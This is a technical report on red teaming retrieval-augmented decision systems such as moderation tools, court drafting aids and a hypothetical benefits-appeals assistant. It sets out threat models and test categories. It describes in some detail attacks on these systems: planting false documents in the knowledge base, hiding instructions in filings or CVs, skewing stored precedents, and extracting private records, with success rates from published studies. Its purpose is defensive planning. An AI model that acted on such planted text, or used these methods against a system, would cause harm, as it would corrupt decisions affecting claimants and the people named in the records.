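# Threat models and test categories for red teaming retrieval-augmented decision systems

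## How a retrieval-augmented decision system works and what red teaming it means

In a retrieval-augmented decision system, a language model decides a case, or advises the person who decides it, after looking up stored documents or past cases. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give the model information that was not in its training data, such as this month's policy circular or an organisation's private files. The organisation can change the basis of later decisions by editing the document collection, without retraining the model. People outside the organisation can also influence decisions through the documents they write. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, is one way to learn how far that influence goes.

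### From a new case to a stored decision

Suppose someone posts a comment in an online forum, and a moderation system has to keep it or remove it. The system can look up stored documents, records or past decisions, which together form its knowledge base. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) writes the knowledge base as D = {d_1, ..., d_n}, where n is the number of items, and the incoming text, here the comment, as a query q.

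The system first turns the comment into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers act as coordinates, so an insult aimed at cyclists lies near other insults aimed at cyclists, even if they share few words, and far from a question about tyre pressure. The system has already computed an embedding for every item in D and stored the embeddings in a separate database.

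The retriever, R, is the component that picks the few stored items it scores as most relevant to the case in hand. It compares the comment's embedding with the stored ones, often by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula does not measure whether an item is true, recent or written in good faith. The retriever returns the k items with the highest scores (top-k retrieval), written D_q = R(q, D). *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) normally used k = 5. Each retrieved item contained an earlier message and the decision on it, and for one dataset the retriever considered only cases from the same forum. The choice of k also matters to an attacker because it sets how many slots in the results they can try to fill.

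Next the system assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one decision: the operator's instructions, the case and the retrieved items. The instructions in *Case Law Grounding* (2023), for example, told a language model that it was assisting a forum moderator, that it would see comments the moderator had removed or kept, and that it should work out whether each decision was relevant to the new comment. The model, G (for "generator"), then produces its output, y = G(q, D_q). The notation leaves out the instructions, which usually stay the same from case to case. Arzanipour and colleagues note that the output draws on the model's training as well as the retrieved items, so two models can give different answers when they receive the same five cases.

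Their sequence ends with y. Many decision systems have one more step, in which the operator stores the new case and its outcome in D. The case can then serve as a precedent, a past case with its outcome that the retriever may return to guide a new decision. The output of one decision can therefore become part of the input to a later one.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

A moderation system from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, shows this loop. The system, described in *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), retrieves the 16 cases nearest to a new post from a library of 40,000. Each retrieved case that is similar enough to the post counts as one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. No language model weighs the cases after retrieval, so the system is borderline under the definition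 used here, but it shows how much can be decided from precedents alone. When the platform's policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the models. New cases go into a separate log, and a batch joins the library only after human moderators have checked a sample and agreed with at least 95% of its labels.

Brazil's labour courts use a program called Galileu, which reads the filings in a lawsuit, generates reports and helps to draft decisions, according to a list of court AI projects on the website of the regional labour court TRT-14. TRT-4, the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul, trains its staff to draft appeal opinions with it. The course outline, TRT-4's *Treinamento Galileu 2º Grau* (2025), describes a second program, PangeaGAB, where a judge's chambers keep their model texts and which serves as Galileu's database. A draft can therefore draw on both filings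 written by the parties' lawyers and model texts written by the chambers.

In the United Kingdom, asylum caseworkers use Asylum Policy Search, a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in a claimant's country. In a pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool spent on average 37 minutes less per case on this research than colleagues without it. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament, in the Home Office's answer *Asylum* (2026), that the department had fully rolled out the tool and had designed it so that nobody could decide a claim with it alone. The Open Rights Group objects in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the tool writes new text and can therefore leave out facts that bear on a claim. Caseworkers have to open the full policy note, but this protects claimants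 from such omissions only to the extent that caseworkers read it.

### What retrieval changes for an attacker

An attacker who wants to change a model's answer has to alter the model or get at the prompt, unless the system uses retrieval. In that case, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, "an attacker need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt". The attacker needs only a write path, which is any route by which someone's text can enter the knowledge base or the context.

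In decision systems, the write paths are often part of the service. A court has to accept filings from both sides, and a platform exists to accept posts. The people who write these texts usually have a stake in the outcome. Tavares (2026) reported in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that lawyers in Brazil have hidden text in filings to manipulate courts' AI tools. The asylum tool is less exposed to this kind of manipulation because the Home Office writes the policy notes itself and claimants have no direct way to add to them.

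Text in a filing enters the context only for that filing's case, unless the system stores it. Text in the knowledge base stays there until someone removes it, and until then the retriever may return it for every similar case. Its author does not need to be present or know which cases it will affect.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works on the security of retrieval systems that appeared between May 2020 and April 2026. Of the 64 that focus mainly on attacks, 42 start by planting content before retrieval, 16 try to extract protected information, five interfere with retrieval itself, and one starts from instructions in retrieved text. The last figure understates the interest in hidden instructions, because the survey classifies each work by where the attacker first acts, and several of the planting attacks plant hidden instructions. The counts also reflect what researchers chose to study, which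 may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

For buyers of such a system, the survey implies that a vendor's safety tests of the model alone leave much of the risk unexamined. Training a model to resist harmful requests, or screening text for injected instructions, can help once a bad document has reached the model, but neither by itself stops someone from planting the document or from extracting private records through ordinary-looking questions.

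### Red teaming, accuracy testing and audit

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems, with independent evaluators playing the intruder. For AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It adds that this testing is often done in a controlled environment and with the developers.

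That wording would also cover much ordinary testing. Red teaming differs in practice because the testers act as someone who wants the system to fail and choose their inputs accordingly.

In an accuracy test, by contrast, testers take a sample of cases that resembles ordinary use, compare the system's answers with answers known to be right, and report the share that match. Lu and colleagues did this with 5,000 posts from the platform, using labels from expert moderators. The researchers wrote none of the posts to defeat the system. The Home Office looked more broadly at time saved, users' confidence and the quality of a sample of decisions. In its small pilot, the search tool did not appear to affect decision quality, but none of the evaluation's six questions concerned a person trying to mislead the tool, so the finding applies only to honest use.

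A system's accuracy on ordinary cases and a red team's success rate against it cannot be inferred from each other. A system that gets 98 of 100 ordinary cases right may still fail every case written to exploit a particular flaw, because accuracy is averaged over cases as they arise, while an attacker chooses which cases to submit. If a red team succeeds in half of its attempts, that does not show that half of the system's everyday decisions are wrong.

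An audit compares a system, its records and its controls with a written standard. TRT-4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026) records a similar but lighter check. The court's committee applied a resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice and classed Galileu as low risk, on the condition that a judge supervises the drafting and decides the final text. It classed Chat-JT, a chatbot, as high risk because users can converse with it freely. The committee based both classifications on what the tool does and who oversees it. A red team would then test the condition on Galileu by checking whether a supervising judge notices when a misleading filing has distorted the draft.

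Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* against using "red teaming" to mean AI testing in general. In its account, red teaming is one phase of a broader search for failures, and a legal requirement to "red-team" could mean almost anything without an agreed definition. A contract that requires red teaming without defining it has the same problem.

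Majumdar and colleagues think that red teaming of AI has narrowed to finding flaws in models. They want it to cover the whole system from conception onward, with lawyers, managers and subject experts working alongside engineers. Their case is strong for retrieval-augmented decision systems, where the weakness may lie in who is allowed to add a document or in how quickly a reviewer signs off. Most published tests of these systems are narrower. Researchers build a pipeline in the laboratory, attack it and measure the effect on the output, usually without including the person who would act on it.

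### What attacks damage, and how testers count success

Computer security traditionally groups harms under three properties, and Xu and colleagues apply all of them to retrieval. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter what the system stores, retrieves or concludes. An attack on integrity pushes the system towards content that the attacker chose. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to restricted information can get it. Retrieval complicates this because a document may properly support an answer even though the person receiving the answer isn't allowed to see the document. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose replies could let an outsider infer that a particular diagnosis is on file, and so learn something about a named patient. Availability means that the system answers legitimate requests when needed, and an attack on it makes the system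 refuse or fail.

Four categories of attack follow from these properties and from the way the pipeline works:

- Context manipulation changes a decision by getting false evidence or hidden instructions into the context.
- Precedent gaming changes later decisions by influencing which past cases the system stores or retrieves.
- Extraction uses the system's answers to learn what the knowledge base contains, beyond what the user may see.
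- Degradation makes the system refuse, slow down, cost more or decide worse, without steering it to a chosen outcome.

Context manipulation and precedent gaming attack integrity, and extraction attacks confidentiality. Degradation mainly affects availability, although a system that answers promptly but badly has also lost some integrity.

"Precedent gaming" is not an established research term, so the evidence comes from work under other names. Xu and colleagues, for instance, list under "knowledge poisoning" several attacks that plant records in the memory of AI agents to affect what the agents later retrieve, plan or do. AI agents are programs that let a language model carry out tasks in several steps. Other evidence comes from studies of moderation by past cases, which focused mostly on accuracy. Neither body of work was designed to test a court or a benefits office, so how well its results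 carry over has to be judged case by case.

For all four categories, researchers most often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a success condition fixed in advance. The rate depends heavily on that condition. Suppose testers plant one false document for each of 200 cases. The retriever returns the document in 150 cases, the model's draft changes in the attacker's favour in 60, and a human reviewer signs the altered draft in 10. The attack success rate is 75% if success means retrieval, 30% if it means a changed draft, and 5% if it means a changed decision.

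## Writing the threat model before choosing tests

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can read, write and query, what they know and what they want. Testers need one before they choose tests, because every published attack assumes a particular attacker. In *PoisonedRAG*, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues compare, the attacker succeeded in 97% of attempts on one set of questions. But that attacker knew each question in advance and could add five passages to the knowledge base for each one, so the figure is little help in judging a system whose users can only attach files to their own cases.

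Planners can build the threat model in five steps before choosing tests. They list every write path, list who can query the system and what those people see, and then state what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and how long the attack's effect would last.

To see how the steps work, suppose a public agency refuses someone a disability benefit and the person appeals. An assistant reads the evidence in the claimant's file, retrieves passages from the agency's staff guidance and the five most similar past appeals, and drafts a recommendation to allow or dismiss the appeal. An appeals officer reads the draft and decides.

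### List every write path

The appeals assistant has three write paths. Claimants upload evidence, such as medical letters and bank statements. Policy staff publish guidance on how to apply the rules. When an appeal closes, the system stores a summary of the case and its outcome as a precedent. For each path, the planner should write down who can put text in, who checks it first and who can take it out.

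People often upload documents that they did not write. A claimant's file may hold letters from a doctor, a landlord and a former employer, and one of those writers may want the appeal to fail. Only the system writes stored decisions, but each summary draws on the claimant's evidence, so a sentence from an upload can end up in the knowledge base. A planner who lists only the people with permission to edit the database will miss this route. A representative who handles hundreds of appeals also influences the collection by choosing which appeals to bring.

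*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that planted text must meet to change an answer. It must be similar enough to the query for the retriever to return it, and misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. Claimants' uploads don't have to meet the first condition, because the assistant reads the whole file regardless of similarity. Claimants therefore have the surest way to get text into the assistant's context, even though they have the fewest permissions.

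The planner should also note how the system selects, orders and cuts text when the material is too long for the model to read at once. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as a critical but underexplored target. An attacker can exploit the length limit to push legitimate evidence out of the context. This is hard to detect because each document may look harmless and relevant on its own, and the damage comes from documents displacing one another.

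### List who can query the system and what they see

Appeals officers can ask the assistant as many questions as they like. They see the draft, the guidance it cites and the five past appeals. The supplier's engineers may see logs of all this. Claimants never type anything into the assistant and receive one decision letter, perhaps weeks after they appeal.

Filing an appeal is still a query, because it makes the system retrieve documents and produce an answer that the claimant eventually sees in some form. A representative with 300 clients receives 300 such answers and can compare them. In a decision system, the same act often lets a person both write and query.

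What people see besides the answer also matters. Palanisamy and colleagues list ranked results, similarity scores, citations and repeated patterns in responses among the signals that can reveal whether a document, topic or person is in the index, even when the system never shows the document. A letter from the agency that mentions "a similar appeal decided in March" reveals more than one that cites only the regulations.

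### State what the attacker knows

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers by two properties. The first is access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's weights or the document embeddings. The second is prior knowledge of the data, meaning the text used to train the model, the contents of the knowledge base or both. Crossing the two gives four types:

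| | No prior knowledge of the data | Some or full knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| **White-box access** | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The Unaware Observer is the weakest attacker and the Aware Insider is the strongest. Arzanipour and colleagues do not rank the other two, because their relative strength depends on the goal. An attacker who wants to confirm that a particular medical report is on file gains a lot from already having a copy, while one who wants a planted document to rank highly may gain more from inspecting the retriever.

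The attacker types help a planner reject tests that assume too much access. A published attack that needs the retriever's weights does not represent an ordinary claimant. It may represent an outsider if the agency uses a retriever that anyone can download, because the outsider can then study a copy. The planner should therefore record access separately for each component.

"Insider" here refers to access to the model, not employment. An appeals officer who knows hundreds of past decisions but cannot inspect the model is an Aware Observer, as are a claimant and a journalist who have read the published guidance. The three have very different powers. The officer's decisions become precedents and the claimant can add documents to a file, while the journalist can do neither.

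This happens because the scheme does not classify attackers by whether they can add documents to the knowledge base. Arzanipour and colleagues define an attack that works this way, but they do not say which of the four types can carry it out. The scheme also leaves out attackers who are legitimate parties to the case. An agency can block a stranger who floods its website, but it generally has to accept a claimant's evidence, and it cannot treat a one-sided account as an attack when parties to a dispute are expected to give one. The planner has to record whether each attacker can add documents and whether they are a party to the case, and to decide with the agency's lawyers where advocacy ends and manipulation begins.

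### State the goal as a condition that testers can check

"The attacker wants to win the appeal" is too vague to test. Arzanipour and colleagues formally define three attacks, and their definitions show how much depends on the wording.

For planted documents, which they call D_poi, the altered knowledge base is D′ = D ∪ D_poi. The attack succeeds on a chosen query q* if

R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

The condition is met when the retriever returns at least one planted document, whatever the model then does with it. An agency worried about wrongly allowed appeals needs a stricter condition.

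The basic condition for a leak is that a piece of sensitive text appears word for word in the answer. A looser condition counts any answer whose similarity to a retrieved document reaches a threshold τ. A paraphrase of a claimant's diagnosis could harm the claimant as much as a verbatim copy, but it would not meet the first condition and, depending on τ, might not meet the second.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in the knowledge base, and Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game. A challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document d* from inside or outside the knowledge base. The attacker sends a query, receives the answer together with d*, and guesses where d* came from. A blind guess is right half the time, so the system protects membership if no attacker's chance of being right differs from 1/2 by more than a negligible amount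 δ. In the appeals example, d* could be a named person's appeal, and its presence alone would reveal that the person had claimed a disability benefit.

The goal also has to include whether the attacker knows the target in advance. In a fixed-target test, the attacker knows the exact queries or records beforehand. In an open-target test, the attacker wants to affect future queries or recover records without knowing what they contain. For example, a claimant who wants to win one appeal has a fixed target, while someone who tries to influence every later appeal about care needs by planting a false guidance note has an open one.

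The two settings need different experiments. For a fixed target, testers can prepare a document for a known appeal and check the result. For an open target, they have to finish the planted text before measuring its effect on appeals they did not use to write it. Otherwise they will overestimate what an attacker who doesn't know the appeals in advance could achieve.

### State how long the effect lasts

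A misleading letter in a claimant's file affects one appeal unless the system stores it, but an item planted in the knowledge base can affect many appeals. Palanisamy and colleagues point out that a single exploit can reach all users of a centralised system, where everyone uses the same index and model.

Removing the item may not end the damage in a system that stores its own decisions. Suppose a false guidance note stays in place for 30 days, the agency decides 40 appeals a day, and the retriever returns the note in 5% of them. The note then reaches the context in 60 appeals. Deleting it does nothing for those 60 claimants, and the system may already have stored their outcomes as precedents. The agency can find the affected appeals only if it logged which items the retriever returned for each one.

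The threat model should therefore state how long the planted text can stay in the system and how long its effects can last after it is removed. Testers can check the effects by planting an item, letting the system decide and store some test appeals, removing the item, and running new appeals. Xu and colleagues recommend similar tests across sessions for systems with memory, because planted records can affect later queries and actions.

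### Place each threat in the SLOT scheme

Once the planner has described the threats, the next task is to find published tests that match them. Xu and colleagues' labelling scheme, SLOT, is useful for this. The letters stand for surface, layer, objective and target. The surface is the point at which the attacker first acts, and there are four:

- S1, knowledge poisoning: the attacker plants content before retrieval.
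- S2, retrieval manipulation: the attacker alters the query, the ranking or the retriever.
- S3, context exploitation: retrieved text carries instructions or other triggers to the model.
- S4, private knowledge extraction: the attacker infers or recovers protected content.

Four layers of defence, L1 to L4, correspond to the surfaces. L1 protects the stored content, L2 hardens retrieval, L3 limits what harmful text can do once the model reads it, and L4 controls access and disclosure. The objectives are the three security properties: integrity (O1), availability (O2) and confidentiality (O3). The target is either fixed (T1) or open (T2).

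The false guidance note in the appeals example is labeled S1/O1/T2 because someone plants it before retrieval to change the results of appeals not yet filed. An attempt to learn whether a named person has appealed is labeled S4/O3/T1. An attempt to copy as many past decisions as possible has the same surface and objective but an open target, so it is labeled S4/O3/T2. A planner can look up studies with the same label and set aside those with a different one.

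Hidden instructions in a claimant's upload are harder to classify. If the assistant splits uploads into passages, indexes them and retrieves the relevant ones, the attacker first acts by planting content, so the label is S1. If it pastes the whole upload into the context, S3 fits better, but the attack may fall outside the scheme because there is no retrieval, and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that do not use the path to external knowledge. The claimant does the same thing in both cases, but the label depends on an engineering decision that the claimant can't see.

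SLOT also gives context manipulation and precedent gaming the same label when both work through the knowledge base. A false guidance note and an attempt to skew the body of past decisions are both S1/O1/T2. But the second may involve no false text, only genuine appeals selected for their effect, so a defence that looks for malicious documents would find nothing. Like Arzanipour and colleagues' types, the labels do not record whether the attacker is a party to the case. They also omit how long the effect lasts and whether a person reviews the output.

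Xu and colleagues partly make up for this with a minimum reporting card for each study. Besides the labels, the card covers the attacker's knowledge and access, the attack budget (such as the number of planted documents), the configuration of the system under attack, and the study's assumptions. It also covers the system's usefulness on legitimate tasks, its speed, the uncertainty of the results, and whether the attacker adapted to the defences. A buyer could require this card from a red team and add lines for the attacker's standing in the case, the duration of the effect, and the role of human reviewers.

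### Where published testing is thin

Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works: 64 attack papers, 56 that mainly present defences and 15 that mainly evaluate security. Two comparisons are directly relevant to decision systems. Stored content is what 42 of the attack papers act on, but only 4 of the defence papers work mainly by protecting it. Open targets appear in 31 attack papers, compared with 2 defence papers and 1 evaluation paper.

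Another 33 defence papers act during retrieval or after it, and many of them aim to catch or outvote planted text, so the first comparison does not mean that planted documents usually meet no defence. But filters at these stages often rely on harmful text looking unusual, and recent attacks use fluent text that fits its surroundings. A forged guidance note in the agency's house style would be an example. Of the four papers on protecting stored content, two deal with prevention and concern where content came from. The other two deal with investigation and trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible.

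The gap in open-target work is worse for decision systems than the totals suggest. Both open-target defences protect confidentiality, and *KE-Bench*, the only evaluation study centred on open targets, also deals with confidentiality because it measures extraction. By Xu and colleagues' labels, no defence paper in the survey is mainly about keeping decisions sound across unknown future cases. The benchmark *PoisonArena* partly covers this by testing whether attacks still work when the same queries are reworded. An agency that fears a slow shift in its past decisions will find few ready-made tests and will probably have to commission its own.

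These counts depend on how the researchers chose the papers. They screened 17,256 records with a language model and reached 552 eligible works. Experts then selected 132 of those and added three more. The researchers say their figures show broad patterns, not exact measurements of the field. Only a very different selection would close a gap of 42 to 4.

Mu and colleagues found a milder imbalance in a review of 152 papers. Data poisoning was the largest topic, at 28.4% of the security literature they charted, compared with 14.9% for general defence frameworks and 10.4% for privacy protection. Their categories differ from Xu and colleagues', so the percentages are not directly comparable, but both reviews found more work on planting bad content than on any one kind of defence against it.

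### Check the model against official and community guidance

Public guidance has begun to cover retrieval as a separate security topic. On 17 November 2026, ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems, and the risks in how they access, select and use outside sources. In presenting it, ANSSI warns that attackers are already using some of the published attacks.

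That scope is wider than that of ANSSI's earlier guide to generative AI, which excluded privacy, the protection of personal data and security issues linked to data quality. Those exclusions would have left out much of the problem for the appeals assistant, since its knowledge base consists largely of personal data and the quality of its drafts depends on its source documents. ANSSI's three properties match SLOT's objectives, and its focus on how sources are selected supports starting with write paths.

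The best-known community reference is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranked list of security risks. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Several entries correspond to the four attack categories. Prompt injection (ranked first) includes hidden instructions and so falls under context manipulation, as does much of data and model poisoning (fifth). Sensitive information disclosure (second) overlaps with extraction. Unbounded consumption (sixth) is a form of degradation in which an attacker disrupts the service or runs up its costs. None of the ten headings refers to precedent gaming, though data and model poisoning is the nearest.

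Two lower entries could fill gaps in the appeals agency's threat model. SC Media reports that the ninth entry, on vector and embedding weaknesses, covers systems shared by several customers. One customer may be able to infer things about another's documents even when login controls work. If the supplier also hosts the assistant for other agencies, those agencies' staff belong on the list of people who can query it. The eighth entry, on hidden context exposure, covers material that the model reads but users are not supposed to see. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that this includes retrieved policy text, and that OWASP advises designers to assume people can discover it. The threat model should therefore allow for claimants who know the agency's unpublished guidance.

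The ranking is a poor guide to how likely each attack is in a particular system. OWASP based three-quarters of the weighting on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach the public record.

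That explanation is plausible, but the count could also be low because practitioners overrate the risk or because agencies detect it poorly. An agency that never notices hidden text in an upload can't report it. Misinformation, which covers false or unsupported output with or without an attacker, showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. A planner for the appeals assistant should therefore expect ordinary errors to produce wrong drafts too, and should run the same appeals without an attack to measure how often that happens.

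OWASP comes closer than either academic scheme to describing an attacker who is a party to the case. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, describes an unqualified job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, leading the employer's screening system to recommend them. The applicant is entitled to submit a CV, just as a claimant is entitled to submit evidence. But the scenario is only an illustration and doesn't include a success rate or describe how a human recruiter would respond.

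### Choose tests for the appeals assistant

The planner can write each threat as a short statement and choose a test for it. For the uploads, the statement might be: "A claimant uploads a document to get their own appeal allowed. They have read the published guidance, cannot inspect the model and will receive one decision letter." Anyone who appeals can do this, so testers should cover it early in the programme. They can add hidden instructions or false evidence to the files of test appeals, then record whether the recommendation changes and whether an officer accepts the changed recommendation. They should also check whether any of the added text reaches the stored summary.

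Far fewer people write staff guidance, but each item can affect many appeals. The first test needs no language model. Testers try to get an unauthorised note through the agency's publication process. Even if the process stops that note, they should also place a false note directly in a test copy of the knowledge base and measure its effect on appeals they have not seen before. OWASP recommends designing on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and the same reasoning applies to a publication check.

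Past decisions need two kinds of test because people can influence them in two ways. Someone with access to the system's records could insert a false decision, whereas a representative could affect the collection only through real appeals, so a test with inserted records would overstate the representative's influence. For extraction, testers should run separate tests using only what an officer sees and only what a claimant sees, since an officer could carry out an attack that needs hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but a claimant who gets a single letter could not. For degradation, testers can measure how much extra time and money an unusual file takes to process, and whether stored text can make the assistant refuse to draft.

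The planner should also record which threats the programme leaves out, and why. The agency might decide not to test an attack that requires changing the retriever's weights, because only the supplier can do that and the contract already provides for a separate audit. If the supplier later lets outside consultants adjust the retriever, that reason no longer holds. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency response team, calls for regular reassessment of threats involving generative AI because attackers and organisations are quickly changing how they use it. A change in the system can matter just as much. If the agency gave claimants a chat window, they could ask repeated questions, and extraction tests that had represented only officers would also represent the public.

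The table compares the four categories across decision systems in general. The entries describe typical attacks, and a particular system may need different ones.

| Category | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Property violated | Persistence | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context manipulation | A write path into one case file or the knowledge base | For hidden instructions, little more than that a model reads the file; for false evidence, an idea of the questions it must answer | Integrity | One case if the system keeps nothing; otherwise until someone removes the text | The opposing party or the body that pays; later parties if the text stays in the knowledge base |
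| Precedent gaming | The ability to bring cases that the system will store, or to write records directly | What makes cases count as similar and how the system records outcomes; not the exact future cases | Integrity | As long as the cases remain stored, and longer if later precedents rest on them | People with similar cases later, who had no part in the earlier ones |
| Extraction | Queries, often many, and sight of the answers or citations | For membership inference, the document or details from it; for bulk copying, little at the start | Confidentiality | Permanent, because nobody can recall disclosed information | The people described in the records, and the organisation that holds them |
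| Degradation | Queries or submissions that use up resources, or a write path for text that causes refusals or poor answers | Little for general disruption; the likely subject of future cases for selective refusals | Availability, and integrity if decisions get worse | Until the requests stop or someone removes the text; backlogs last longer | Everyone waiting for a decision, and the operator that bears the cost |

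## Testing for false evidence in the knowledge base

False evidence is stored text that reads like an ordinary source but supports a conclusion the attacker wants. In the appeals assistant, it could be a guidance note that gives the wrong waiting period or a case summary that misstates why an appeal succeeded. The attacker can add or edit some stored text but cannot change the model, the retriever or the operator's instructions. They may want the assistant to answer a factual question wrongly or to shift a judgement, such as how severe a claimant's care needs are. Unlike hidden instructions, false evidence gives the model no orders, so a filter that looks for orders will not catch it.

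Small edits to genuine documents can be especially hard to spot. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a checking program that reliably blocked injected instructions but had trouble with changes to existing text, such as one name swapped for another. Changing "three months" to "six months" in a benefits rule would be a similar edit.

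### Being retrieved and being believed

Planted text has to meet the two conditions described earlier: the retriever must return it, and the model must believe it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In their set-up, the attacker picks M questions and a wrong answer y*_i for each question q_i, then adds the texts D_poi to the knowledge base D. In the notation used earlier, the attack success rate is

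(1/M) Σ_i 1[ G(q_i, R(q_i, D ∪ D_poi)) = y*_i ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The retriever R sits inside the model G in this formula, so a low score does not reveal which of the two stopped the attack.

Zou and colleagues compared texts written to meet only one of the two conditions, being retrieved and leading the model to the attacker's answer, with texts written to meet both. They planted five texts for each question, and the retriever returned five. Texts that closely matched the question but offered no answer filled every place in the context, yet produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Plausible false accounts written without regard to retrieval filled about half of the places and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. Texts written to meet both conditions filled 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

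When the attacker plants a single document per question, *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall attack success rate as ASR = ASR_r × ASR_g, where ASR_r is the share of planted documents that the retriever returns and ASR_g is the share of those that mislead the model. An overall rate of 30% could mean that the retriever returns 30% of the planted documents and all of those mislead the model, or that the retriever returns all of them and 30% mislead the model. The first system could lose most of its protection if its retriever were replaced, and the second could if its model were replaced.

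Some studies test retrieval alone. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted one unrelated sentence into passages relevant to a query. The altered passage still reached the top five in 33% to 66% of trials, depending on the retriever. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) added five documents aimed at each query, about 0.1% of the collection. On a set of scientific claims, this lowered a standard score for ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.183, where 1 is perfect. According to the paper, its reliability score is not the probability of a wrong answer.

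Indirect estimates of a planted passage's effect on a model can also mislead. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) counted a planted passage as successful if it was more similar to the question than the original passages and lowered the estimated probability of the right answer. By that standard, 89.8% of the passages from a version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on one set of questions. Yet GPT-4o, which gave the final answers, got 83% of the questions right under attack and 82% without it. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to other attacks, since the paper's own attack cut its accuracy on another set from 92% to 7%. Testers should therefore record the retrieved passages and the model's final answer, and treat any estimate made between those two steps as a diagnostic.

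### Five planted texts for five places

PoisonedRAG is the usual starting point for these tests. Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker knew the exact question but could not read the knowledge base, query the model or inspect the retriever.

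With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the sampled questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, its success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively.

The size of the knowledge base is a poor measure of how hard the attack is, because even among millions of texts, the five planted ones have to outrank only the few honest texts that best match the question. They nearly always did, so the model usually received no honest evidence. When Zou and colleagues let the retriever return more than five texts, the extra ones were honest and the success rate fell. The appeals assistant retrieves five past appeals, so someone who could insert five false ones might displace the rest in the same way.

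Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they checked the answers by reading them, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate for PaLM 2 rose by one percentage point. This way of counting was therefore fairly accurate here, but it would be less accurate for appeal recommendations, which may mention a false claim in order to reject it.

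### One document against a reasoning model

Song and colleagues allowed the attacker only one document per question, so up to four of the five documents in the context were genuine. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, on 100 questions from each of the same three sets. The attack succeeded in 52% to 80% of cases.

Most of the variation in the overall rate came from how often the planted document misled the model once retrieved. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned the document in 97% of Qwen3's cases, and the document misled the model in 82.5% of those, for an overall rate of 80%. On Natural Questions, GLM4.5's retrieval rate was also 97%, but the document misled the model in only 53.6% of those cases, for an overall rate of 52%. One of the nine published results does not match the product of these two rates. For GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO, they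 multiply to 52%, but the published figure is 59%.

This attacker planted fewer documents than the one in PoisonedRAG but had much more access. They could query the system, read its reasoning, see which documents it had retrieved and revise the planted document over up to three rounds. Without those revisions, the success rate fell to between 21% and 47%. In the appeals example, an officer could rehearse an attack this way but a claimant could not. Documents revised against one model were less successful against another in 15 of the 18 combinations that Song and colleagues tried. An outsider who knows which model the agency uses, and can rent the same one, therefore has an advantage over one who has to guess.

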